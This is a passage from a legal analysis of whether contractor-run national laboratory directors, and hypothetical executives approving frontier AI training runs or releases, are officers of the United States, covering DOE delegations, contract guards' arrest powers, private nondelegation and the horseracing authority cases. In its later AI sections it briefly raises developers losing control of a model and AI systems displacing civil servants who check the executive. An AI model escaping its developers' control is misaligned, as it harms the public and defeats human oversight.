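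The limits on delegation complicate DOE's position. Section 7252 of title 42 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary to delegate functions to "officers and employees of the Department", and a contractor's executive is neither in the ordinary sense. DOE would have to argue that approving these restarts is part of running the laboratory under contract and not one of the Secretary's own functions. That argument fits the defence's account of the directorship, but it is a little awkward because federal officials were making many of the same decisions until recently.

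It is also unclear how often a director would sign. DOE does not define "Senior Contractor Official" as the head of the laboratory, so a contractor could presumably choose a facility manager. The older rules continue to apply under an existing contract until DOE changes it, so practice may differ between sites for some time.

### Guards who can arrest people

Some contractor employees have a power that clearly goes beyond managing property. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2201(k), DOE may authorise guards employed by its contractors and subcontractors to carry firearms. These guards can arrest people without a warrant. OLC's 2007 opinion treats making arrests as a clear example of sovereign power, and guarding a nuclear site is permanent work, so on a literal reading of the opinion these guards hold federal offices.

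A contract guard can arrest someone only at the scene of an offence or while the person is fleeing directly from it. The offence must involve federal property in the custody of DOE or its contractors, or be a crime under the Atomic Energy Act. Part 1047 of DOE's regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, lists all the qualifying offences. The felonies include sabotage, arson, theft of public property and passing on secret nuclear data, and a guard with reasonable grounds can arrest someone for a felony without having seen it. For misdemeanours, such as trespassing on a DOE site or photographing it illegally, the guard must have been present. For any other crime, the guard normally has to call the police or federal agents.

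In 2015, DOE added assaulting a federal officer to the list of crimes for which guards can make arrests, but only for guards who are federal employees. It confirmed in the Federal Register (2015) that contract guards could make arrests for all the crimes already on the list. DOE gave no constitutional reason for the difference. It was mainly concerned with the federal agents who protect shipments of nuclear weapons and materials.

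The usual argument that such guards are not officers relies on *Steele v. United States* (1925). During Prohibition, a federal agent searched a New York building for liquor under a warrant. The defendant argued that the warrant was invalid because the agent was not a "civil officer", as the statute on warrants required. The Supreme Court held that the agent was a civil officer under that statute, though not an officer in the constitutional sense. It added that deputy marshals are not constitutional officers either, although they do much of the work of enforcing federal law.

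If a deputy marshal can arrest people without being an officer, a guard with much narrower powers should not be one. OLC reasoned in January 2025 that a deputy marshal is not an officer because he acts for a superior who holds the legal authority. *Steele* is an imperfect precedent, because the Court was interpreting a statute and no one had asked it whether the agent's appointment was valid. Deputy marshals also differ from contract guards because they work for the government, under a marshal whom the President appointed, while a contract guard's immediate boss works for a company.

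If guards are only assistants, someone above them must hold the power of arrest. That person is probably the Secretary of Energy, who decides which guards to authorise and issues the rules for arrests with the Attorney General's approval. The laboratory director may manage the company that employs the guards, but Congress did not give the director any power to arrest people or to authorise others to do it. If the director did hold that power, the director would resemble the marshal and might need a constitutional appointment.

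An arrest by a contract guard may still be the most likely way for the question of officer status to reach a court. Unlike most people affected by laboratory decisions, the person arrested would have an obvious injury and a reason to object.

### Are today's directors officers?

The table compares each power with OLC's 2007 and 2025 tests for officer status. The 2007 test requires sovereign power in a continuing position, and the 2025 test requires significant authority in a continuing federal position.

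| Power or duty | Whom does it bind? | 2007 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual stockpile assessment | Nobody | Continuing, but no sovereign power | Continuing, but no significant authority |
| Reports of serious weapon problems | The Administrator, who must forward them | Continuing, but no sovereign power | Continuing, but no significant authority |
| Managing staff and buying supplies | The company, its employees and its suppliers | Probably fails, as private or proprietary work | Fails |
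| Research agreements that DOE approves first | The government, by DOE's decision | Probably fails | Fails |
| Research agreements under a waiver | The government, by the director's decision | Arguably meets it | Probably fails |
| Approving the restart of a nuclear facility | The contractor | Probably fails, but arguable | Probably fails |
| Arrests by contract guards (not a director's power) | The person arrested | Meets it on a literal reading | Probably fails |

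Today's directors are probably not officers of the United States. That conclusion is fairly secure under the 2025 test, because directors work for private companies and none of their powers clearly amounts to the significant authority that an officer must also have. A court could overcome the first obstacle by treating the directorship itself as a federal post, and the reporting duties at the weapons laboratories would support that reading. The court would still have to find that the post carries significant authority.

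The 2007 test gives a closer result. A director who signs research agreements under a waiver and approves restarts exercises some authority without a federal official's prior approval, and the position continues from one director to the next. A few more delegations like those of August 2026 could make the director an officer under that test. DOE could easily reduce this risk by having a federal official sign the agreements and approve the restarts.

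The directors of civilian laboratories such as Fermilab are even less likely to be officers of the United States. They can also sign research agreements, but they have no role in the annual stockpile assessment, and Congress does not require them to report to the President on anything comparable.

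## If a director is not an officer, what else limits the power a contractor can hold?

If a court accepts that Triad is private, the Appointments Clause may not apply to its president. But the private nondelegation doctrine would then require a federal agency to supervise how Triad and its president use any federal power they hold.

The Office of Legal Counsel set this doctrine aside in a footnote to its 2007 opinion because the opinion covered only appointments. Congress and the executive branch have also made their own rules about which government work contractors may do.

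### Two coal cases

*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a law to stabilise the coal industry. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, the agreement effectively bound the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power had gone to private people, whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they were regulating.

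Congress tried again in 1937 with a price-setting law, which the Court upheld in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Because the federal commission could approve, reject or change the producers' proposals, the Court found that the producers "function subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them.

A private body can take part in regulation if an agency keeps the power to decide. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal law for delegating power to private parties in 1936, but lower courts have done so since, most recently in a case about horse racing.

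### The horseracing authority

In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and safety rules for thoroughbred racing. Its board is meant to have nine members, five from outside the industry, according to the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). A private committee nominates the members. Anyone who takes part in the races must register with the Authority and agree to obey its rules.

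The Authority writes the rules, but they take effect only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, approves them. Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the Act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view.

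The Authority also enforces the rules, mostly through another private body. It can demand records, search premises, impose fines and bans, and ask a court for an injunction. By June 2026 it had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings, according to Judge Duncan (2026) in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, a decision of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In one case, private investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a vet's trailer. The Authority accepted that he had bought it long before the ban and forgotten it, but he still received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. The FTC declined to review the case.

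These powers are far more clearly governmental than any a laboratory director holds, so the litigation is a hard test of what a private body may do.

### Why the board members were not officers

Gulf Coast Racing, one of the challengers, argued that the Authority's directors were federal officers who had not been validly appointed. The Fifth Circuit applied the *Lebron* test and rejected this argument in June 2026. The Authority's founders had set it up under Delaware law shortly before Congress passed the Act, its purpose was to deal with problems in a private industry, and the government had no part in choosing its board.

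Gulf Coast relied on OLC's 2007 opinion, under which a private person with lasting governmental power can be an officer. Duncan replied that if OLC had meant that test as an alternative to *Lebron*, only the Supreme Court could adopt it.

This is the strongest judicial support so far for the defence of laboratory directors. Triad, which exists to run a government laboratory, resembles the Authority in its origins and board but not in its purpose. The court also considered only whether the company was governmental, and not the better argument against the laboratories, which is that a private company's employee might fill a federal post. It wrote that no case since *Lebron* had applied *Buckley* to private actors, but it did not discuss *Donziger*, in which the Second Circuit treated three private lawyers as officers.

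Gulf Coast warned that Congress could now avoid the Appointments Clause by giving all executive power to a private corporation. The court answered that the private nondelegation doctrine would prevent this. In the same decision, it held that the Authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional under that doctrine.

### Where the courts disagree

The Fifth Circuit first ruled against the Authority in 2022, because the FTC could not reject the Authority's policy choices. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all accepted that this solved the rulemaking problem, but split over enforcement. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the Authority's enforcement powers, while the Fifth held in 2024 that the FTC had too little control over them.

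In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, about a fund that pays for phone and internet services in underserved areas. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund every quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contributions using a private company's financial projections. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appointed the private company's board and approved its budget, the company made no policy, and its projections had no legal effect until the FCC accepted them. The Court then sent the horseracing cases back to be reconsidered, without directly resolving the split.

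The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again in December 2025. The court reasoned that the FTC has the final say because it can review each penalty afresh and make rules about how the Authority conducts investigations. It also pointed out that the Authority had never used its power to sue in federal court.

The Fifth Circuit disagreed again six months later. Duncan wrote that the FTC's review of a penalty comes too late, because the Authority has already searched the owner's property, demanded records and decided the case. The penalties apply during an appeal unless a judge or the FTC suspends them, and an owner who settles may never get a ruling from the FTC. The FTC could not solve this by requiring the Authority to get permission first, because Congress gave these powers to the Authority and an agency cannot rewrite a statute.

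The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about searches, because later review cannot undo a search. The Sixth Circuit's view is more convincing on fines, which the FTC can cancel.

Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The Court extended the deadline for responses to 28 August, according to its docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The law firm FBT Gibbons, in its July note *Off to the Races* (2026), expected the dispute to reach the justices again.

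The D.C. Circuit had also treated timing as important in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, wanted to expel a brokerage called Alpine through a fast-track procedure. Most brokers have to belong to FINRA to do business, so expulsion could have ruined Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court held that Alpine would probably win on its private nondelegation claim and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to review the case. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue.

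### How much supervision would a laboratory need?

On the stricter view, an agency must be able to review, change and reverse a private body's decision before it takes effect. The Sixth Circuit's view is that later review can be enough, at least if the agency can also control the body by making rules.

DOE has more control over its contractors than the FTC has over the Authority. The Fifth Circuit contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can enforce the securities laws itself, end FINRA's role or remove members of FINRA's board for cause. DOE can likewise have a laboratory director removed and can eventually replace the contractor. Many of the directors' powers also come from DOE's own orders and waivers, so DOE could take them back without a change in statute.

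General control may not be enough for a particular decision, though. If a laboratory's approval to restart a nuclear facility were governmental power, then under the stricter view a DOE official would have to be able to stop the restart before it happened. Research agreements that a director signs under a waiver raise a similar problem, because DOE can withdraw the waiver but may not be able to withdraw from an agreement already signed.

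The doctrine applies only to governmental power, so DOE could still argue that both decisions are ordinary management. The annual stockpile assessment is easier to defend because it is only advice, and under *Consumers' Research* agencies may take recommendations from private parties as long as the agencies make the final decision.

### Is a signature enough?

If a DOE official formally approves every proposal from a laboratory but has neither the time nor the expertise to check them, the contractor makes the decisions in practice.

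There is a good argument that this is lawful. In *Consumers' Research*, the private company's projections took effect if the FCC did nothing for 14 days. The Fifth Circuit had considered the FCC's approval little more than a formality, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision and emphasised that the FCC had the chance to revise the projections. Courts are also reluctant to investigate how an official reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said the Secretary of Agriculture should never have had to answer questions about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted.

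The opposing argument is that an agency has not made a decision if it approves one without any real consideration. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit said an agency may seek outside advice but may not "rubber-stamp" decisions made by others. If a signature were always enough, an agency could let outsiders do its work and simply sign the results.

A court would probably accept the signature if the official had enough information and time to refuse. A record of approving everything would not prove much, since the proposals might all have been good. Evidence that the official never received the technical analysis, or had no staff who could understand it, would be more damaging, but a challenger might struggle to obtain it.

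### "Inherently governmental" functions

Federal contracting rules set a separate limit. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers decisions that bind the government by contract or order, significantly affect private people's life, liberty or property, or give someone ultimate control over federal property. It excludes routine internal tasks and advice to officials.

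The Act mainly requires agencies to publish lists of work that is *not* inherently governmental, rather than banning them from hiring contractors to make such decisions. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, gave agencies fuller guidance in Policy Letter 11-01 (2011). According to the letter, some functions are inherently governmental by nature, such as arresting someone, and others are because they involve too much discretion. A contractor should not commit the government to one course of action over another unless existing policy limits the choice and officials have "meaningful oversight". That test is close to private nondelegation, but its oversight requirement more clearly rules out rubber-stamp approval.

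The ban is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, which the executive branch began to overhaul in 2025. Subpart 7.5 of the older text prohibited contracts for inherently governmental functions and gave examples, including setting agency policy and approving federal licences. Section 17.603 prohibited using M&O contracts to determine basic government policies, or to exercise police or regulatory powers in the government's name, except to guard a site. These limits are useful, but the executive branch can change them without a vote in Congress.

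General purchasing rules also give way to more specific statutes. Congress has authorised DOE's contract guards to make arrests and laboratory directors to sign some research agreements, so a purchasing rule could not take those powers away. Restart approvals have no such clear statutory basis, so DOE would have to argue that they are ordinary management.

In *Constitutional Limits on "Contracting Out" Department of Justice Functions* (1990), OLC advised that the Justice Department could hire companies for purely internal tasks, since that work neither changes outsiders' legal rights nor involves significant policymaking, but that only officers could exercise significant authority under federal law. This reasoning depended on applying the Appointments Clause to contractors, which OLC refused to do in 1996. If the defence is right that the clause does not cover a private company's staff, the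 1990 opinion loses most of its force as a limit on laboratory directors.

### Who can enforce these limits?

People regulated by a private body can usually bring a private nondelegation claim. The Fifth Circuit let the horse owners sue without waiting for a penalty, because they already had to obey the Authority's rules. A laboratory mostly directs its own employees and suppliers, so few people are in that position with one.

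The contracting rules are harder to enforce. Policy Letter 11-01 states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Contractors and federal employees' representatives can challenge an agency's list under the FAIR Act, but the agency itself decides the challenge and any appeal. A company can protest the terms of a contract it hopes to win, but it has little reason to argue that no company should do the work. That leaves enforcement to the agency that wrote the contract, its inspector general and Congress.

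### Are these limits weaker than appointment?

Paul Verkuil, an administrative law scholar and critic of government by contract, argued in *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007) that officials must make important public decisions themselves, and that heavy use of contractors can leave agencies without enough capable staff to oversee them. The weapons laboratories are a fair example of this risk because few federal staff supervise them.

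In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Supreme Court held that two layers of job protection put the members of the accounting board too far beyond the President's control. Law professor Kimberly Brown argued in *Government by Contract and the Structural Constitution* (2011) that contractors can be even further from that control, yet the same constitutional concern about accountability rarely extends to them. The Sixth Circuit upheld the horseracing law, but wrote that unchecked federal power should not go to a private body that is "not elected, nominated, removable, or impeachable".

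Supervision leaves an appointed official responsible for a contractor's decisions. If DOE must approve what a laboratory does, the Secretary cannot blame a contractor such as Triad for the result, and the President can dismiss the Secretary.

Private nondelegation is also stricter than the Appointments Clause in one respect. In the Fifth Circuit's view, a private body with governmental power often needs its decisions reviewed before they take effect, whereas a properly appointed inferior officer's decisions can take effect at once and be reviewed later. A violation can also be harder to fix. A department head can often cure a bad appointment by appointing the same person again, but the Fifth Circuit held the Authority's enforcement powers invalid altogether, and only Congress can repair the statute.

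That is a good reply when someone can sue and the court requires review in advance. The critics are more persuasive about decisions that harm nobody in particular, such as a poor choice of weapons research. In those cases, the limit on the contractor depends mostly on whether DOE has the staff and the will to say no.

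## Would an executive who approves frontier AI training runs or releases be an officer?

An executive who decides only what their own company trains and sells is not an officer of the United States, however powerful the model. The answer is uncertain for a contractor's executive who can give away a model that the government owns. If a statute requires other companies to get the executive's permission, the executive is probably an officer, and the arrangement would be legally vulnerable even if a court held otherwise.

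### Who decides now

In the United States, AI companies approve their own training runs and releases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acted alone when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest part of a training run. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 and said that no security incident had prompted it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

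The federal government has more influence over releases. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order planning a "voluntary framework" for the government to review frontier models, the most capable of their time. The order does not create a licensing system. The law and policy journal Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have stopped any permit system that lacked such authority.

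The government soon controlled a release by another route. On 12 June it ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to take the two models, its most powerful, off the market (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal, and the models returned on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix 2026) treats the order as evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system.

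Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the restriction to pressure from the administration. OpenAI accepted it but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". In mid-October, Conner wrote that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

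On 29 September, six AI companies also signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

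Under all these arrangements, the company executives remain private people. The federal official who gives the order needs a valid appointment, because anyone who can keep a product off the market has significant authority on almost any reading of *Buckley*. That official may be hard to identify. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

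### Proposals that would move the decision

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to go further and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also block training that it considered too risky. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI* (Parekh 2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

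Under that plan, companies would keep their laboratories and the government would have the power to stop them, so it does not use the M&O model. The same is true of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026 under which the government could "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic also wants governments and industry to build up a supply of qualified independent evaluators. Evaluators who only test models and report what they find would resemble the investigators in *Buckley*, whose work did not count as significant authority. Their position would be different if the law required their approval before a release.

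The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a weaker proposal, which would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute objected that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The design raises little difficulty under the Appointments Clause because no evaluator's decision would bind a company.

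The proposal closest to a national laboratory is *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The federation wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new federally funded research and development centre, which is a research body that an outside organisation runs for a federal agency. Existing centres include Los Alamos and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA. The AI laboratory would therefore be contractor-run, though not necessarily under an M&O contract, which is only one way to run such a centre.

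The laboratory's director would not approve frontier training runs. It would study and test models that others had trained, help develop standards, and advise Commerce on security and export controls. It might train smaller models for experiments. A prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up.

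The laboratory would, among other tasks, determine whether a model or chip has capabilities that might warrant export controls. That finding is advice as long as a Commerce official then decides what to control. If the law instead imposed controls automatically based on the finding, the laboratory's director would start to resemble the experts in *Braidwood*, whose recommendations obliged insurers to pay.

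None of these proposals would have a contractor's executive approve frontier training runs or releases, so the three contractor cases below are hypothetical. They combine the M&O model with powers that others have proposed giving the government.

### Five cases

Each case raises the same three questions: whether the position is part of the government, whether it is continuing, and whether the decision binds anyone without further approval. The "yes" and "no" answers below assume that the courts keep applying the current tests.

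| Case | Part of the government? | Continuing? | Binds anyone without further approval? | Is the executive an officer? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A private company's executive approves its own run | No | Yes, as a private job | Only the company | No | Very high |
| 2. A contractor's executive starts a run within limits a federal official approved | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Fairly high |
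| 3. The same executive alone releases a government-owned model | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if the executive publishes the weights | Could go either way | Low |
| 4. A statute forbids runs above a compute threshold, by any company, unless this executive certifies them | Probably, when certifying | Yes | Yes, every company that wants to start such a run | Probably | Moderate, but high that the scheme is invalid on some ground |
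| 5. The executive heads a corporation that Congress created and whose board the President appoints | Yes | Yes | Yes for releases, less clearly for runs | Probably | High with power over releases, moderate without it |

### A company approves its own run

An executive of a private AI company uses the company's money and computers with authority from its board and owners. Congress did not create Anthropic or OpenAI, and the government does not choose their boards, so neither company is close to meeting the *Lebron* test for a government body.

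Regulation would not make such an executive an officer. If Congress made the September accord binding, an executive might have to certify every year that the company's controls worked. The chief executives of public companies already have to certify their financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and they are not considered federal officers for doing so. Owing a duty to the government is different from acting on its behalf, as an officer does. Even the broad test that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch favour covers only "federal civil officials" with an ongoing statutory duty, in the wording that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) quoted in 2025.

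Government pressure does not make the executive an officer either, because an executive who responds to federal power is not exercising it. OpenAI was responding to such pressure when it limited the release of GPT-5.6.

Other law still limits what these executives can do. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. Both arguments concern how to regulate a business, and they would make little sense if its chief executive were already a federal official.

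### A contractor starts a run within approved limits

Suppose DOE owns a large computing centre and hires a company under an M&O contract to train AI models there. A federal official approves a plan that sets the model's purpose, the maximum computation, the security measures and the tests the contractor must carry out. The contractor's executive decides when to start and manages the work.

The executive's position would be continuing for the same reasons a laboratory director's is. It would be arguable whether the position was part of the government, as it is at Los Alamos. But the executive would probably not have significant authority, because starting a training run would use money and computing time that an official had already agreed to spend, and would not change the legal rights of anyone outside the laboratory.

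OLC's 2025 opinion supports this result. OLC explained that lawyers who help conduct the government's lawsuits need no constitutional appointment, partly because their discretion is limited and partly because their superiors hold the legal power. Those lawyers are government employees, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a contractor who carries out an approved plan.

But the limits would have to constrain the contractor in practice. If an official approved "the most capable model that the budget allows", the contractor would be making the important choice. The size of a run and the choice of data and training methods largely determine what a model will be able to do, including anything dangerous. The federation cites a panel of experts who thought that the best sponsors of research laboratories set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. That is sensible advice for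 a Mars rover, but in AI it could leave those choices to the contractor, because they look like "how".

Timing is also a difficulty, because a large training run can last for months and developers learn what a model can do partly during training and partly afterwards. An approval that deals only with the start of a run may cover much less than the official thinks.

Even a badly drafted approval would not give the executive power over outsiders, so the executive would probably still not be an officer. The bad drafting would mainly make it harder to argue that an accountable official had made the decision.

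### A contractor releases a government-owned model

Now suppose the same executive can decide alone whether to release the finished model, which the government owns. A release can take two forms, one of which carries more legal risk.

The laboratory might offer the model as a service, so that people send it requests and the weights stay on the laboratory's computers. This kind of release is fairly easy to reverse. When the government objected to Anthropic's models in June, the company could withdraw them and later bring them back. Many companies sell or give away access in this way, and DOE could order the laboratory to stop.

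If the executive publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, so the government permanently loses exclusive control of an asset that can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to create, by the federation's estimate for industry-scale models. The weights would probably come with a licence setting out how the public may use them. Article IV of the Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, so even a properly appointed official needs statutory authority to give it away.

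Issuing a public licence for a government model looks much more like the work of an officer. OLC's 2007 list of sovereign powers included authority over government contracts and authority to set rules for public use of government property, and such a licence has elements of both. The executive would also be committing the government without anyone else's approval.

The defence could reply that universities and laboratories publish software all the time, so this is ordinary "proprietary" work. The contract might also help the defence if it gave the contractor ownership of the weights and the government only a right to use them, because the executive would then be giving away the company's property. But where the government owns the model, the comparison with ordinary software is weak. A court might decide that a routine research agreement is too minor to involve significant authority, but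 it could hardly decide the same about publishing a frontier model.

Under OLC's 2007 test, the executive would probably be an officer. Under the 2025 test, the answer depends on whether a court looks at the private company or at the job. Courts have not settled which to look at for someone who runs a government laboratory. It becomes harder to describe the executive as a supplier the more clearly the decisions they make belong to the government as owner.

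Even if the defence won on this point, a court might still strike down the arrangement. The private nondelegation doctrine would require federal supervision of any governmental power the executive used, and a review after publication would come too late to be of much use.

### A contractor certifies other companies' runs

In this case, Congress bars companies from training a model with more than a threshold amount of computation unless the head of a contractor-run laboratory certifies the run. The threshold might be 10^25 arithmetic operations, the figure in Anthropic's June framework, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic did not propose giving a contractor the power to certify runs.

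The certificate would in effect be a licence, because a company that started without one would break the law even if it used its own money and computers. OLC's 2007 list includes the power to grant licences, and the Court in *Buckley* counted the power to decide who was eligible for public funds as significant authority. The duty would also be continuing, because the statute would give it to whoever headed the laboratory. The phrase "established by law" would give the defence little help, since Congress would have assigned the duty to the position by name.

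The remaining argument against officer status is that the executive works for a private company. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument in June about the directors of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. But the Authority was a private body dealing with a private industry, whereas this statute would give public power to the head of a government laboratory.

The presidents of the Federal Reserve Banks may be a better comparison. OLC regards them as federal officials when they vote on monetary policy, which supports the view that the laboratory's head would hold a federal position at least when deciding on certificates. The comparison is imperfect because a federal board approves the presidents' selection and can remove them.

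If a court disagreed, it would have to consider private nondelegation, and the scheme looks even weaker under that doctrine. In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court objected to a law that gave some coal producers power over their competitors. A contractor that ran an AI laboratory might be an AI company or have one as a partner, and its executive would then decide whether rivals could train their next models.

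A system modeled on aviation might be more defensible. According to Quartz, Amodei has compared AI with aviation as a field in which binding safety rules protect the public from mass harm. Federal law lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration delegate inspections and the issuing of certificates to qualified private people. The administrator can withdraw a delegation at any time, and people affected by a private examiner's decision can ask the administrator to reconsider it. The examiner's signature has legal effect, but the power belongs to a Senate-confirmed official. In the AI case, Congress would give the power directly to the contractor's executive, and no official could overrule the decision.

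### Congress creates the company

Congress could instead charter a corporation to build AI models and let the President appoint its board. This would be close to the facts of the Amtrak cases. If the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of the board, the corporation would almost certainly be part of the government for constitutional purposes, even if its charter called it private. The contract argument would not apply, because nobody would need a contract to run the laboratory.

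Not everyone who works for a government body is an officer, so the answer would also depend on the executive's powers. An executive who could release models, sign major contracts and commit the corporation's funds would probably have significant authority. If the board kept those decisions and the executive only started runs the board had approved, the executive might be an employee rather than an officer.

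The top post in a freestanding federal body is still likely to attract scrutiny. In the 2015 Amtrak case, Justice Samuel Alito, writing only for himself, questioned the appointment of Amtrak's president, who sat on the board but was chosen by its other members. If board members are principal officers, their colleagues cannot appoint them. An AI executive with a vote on the board would face the same objection. An executive who only worked under the board could more easily be an inferior officer, whom Congress could probably let the board appoint.

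A statute alone does not make a body part of the government. The federation also discusses a possible foundation to support the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI. Congress would authorise the foundation as a nonprofit that raises private money. Whether it was part of the government would depend largely on who chose its board.

### Why training and release may differ

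Starting a training run uses money, electricity and computing time, and may create a danger, but it does not usually alter anyone's rights. A release can transfer property, give the public a licence and affect how other laws apply. For example, US export rules have traditionally exempted most published software and technology, so a decision to publish a model could change what other people may lawfully export.

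Refusing to release a model has less legal effect than releasing one. Outsiders normally have no right to a government-owned model, so a refusal takes nothing from them that the law protects.

A federal AI laboratory could make its most dangerous decision without using any power that the Appointments Clause clearly covers, because a model can do harm without being released. Spies can steal its weights before any release, which is one reason Anthropic delayed its next training run. A model that a company uses internally to build its successors could also do harm, and Amodei's proposed waiting period is about such models.

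Congress could change this by attaching legal consequences to the decision to train. The certification statute is one way. Another would be a law protecting a laboratory from lawsuits over any run its executive had approved. People harmed by the model would then lose a legal right because of the executive's decision, which would bind them in a way that an ordinary approval does not. Amodei's position on liability would avoid this problem, since approval would not protect a company from lawsuits.

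### Are the stakes enough?

A critic could object that this analysis misses what matters most, which is how much harm a model could do. Amodei warns that AI systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that developers could lose control of a model. Someone who approves such a model for a federal laboratory may have more power over the public than most Senate-confirmed officials. It seems perverse to call that authority insignificant just because no one's legal rights have changed.

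The case law gives this objection some support. OLC wrote in 2025 that courts look at the "nature and relative importance" of a person's functions. Marshall stressed in *Maurice* that the agent of fortifications had important duties. A 1908 Attorney General opinion distinguished an officer from an employee by the "greater importance, dignity, and independence" of the position. Because the Supreme Court has refused to define the exact limits of significant authority, a court could consider the possible consequences without overruling precedent.

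The reply is that these authorities concern the importance of a legal power. In *Lucia*, the Justice Department described the test as "the power to bind the government or third parties on significant matters". On that view, an officer must be able to bind someone, and the importance of the matter then separates officers from minor employees. A government scientist who handles smallpox could start an epidemic through carelessness, but the law has not given the scientist that power. The SEC judge in *Lucia* was an officer because the judge's ruling on one investment adviser had legal force, even though it mattered little to the country as a whole.

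A test based only on consequences would also be very hard to apply. Nobody knows before a run exactly how dangerous the model will be, so the executive's constitutional status would depend on a forecast. The test would be too broad as well, because a run at a private company may be just as dangerous as one at a federal laboratory, and few people would conclude that the President must appoint the company's chief executive.

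I think — the reply succeeds against the claim that high stakes are enough by themselves.

It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the stakes altogether. Once a decision has some legal effect, its importance helps determine whether the authority to make it is significant. So an executive who can publish a government-owned model has a weaker case for not being an officer than a laboratory director who signs a routine research agreement.

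Congress could also review major government uses of AI itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a process for this that would loosely mirror the confirmation of principal officers. The institute is concerned that AI systems could take over the work of soldiers and civil servants, whose values often differ from the President's and who now act as a check on the executive branch. Congress would examine each major deployment, regardless of who had approved it. This process would add to the Appointments Clause's requirements rather than apply them, and it might address the danger better than a dispute over whether one executive is an officer.

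### Where nuclear laboratories are a poor comparison

Weapons developed at Los Alamos are not tested or used without further decisions by the President and the military. An AI model, by contrast, is usable as soon as the laboratory has trained it. Staff can run it on site or copy it to other computers, so federal officials have fewer natural opportunities to block its use.

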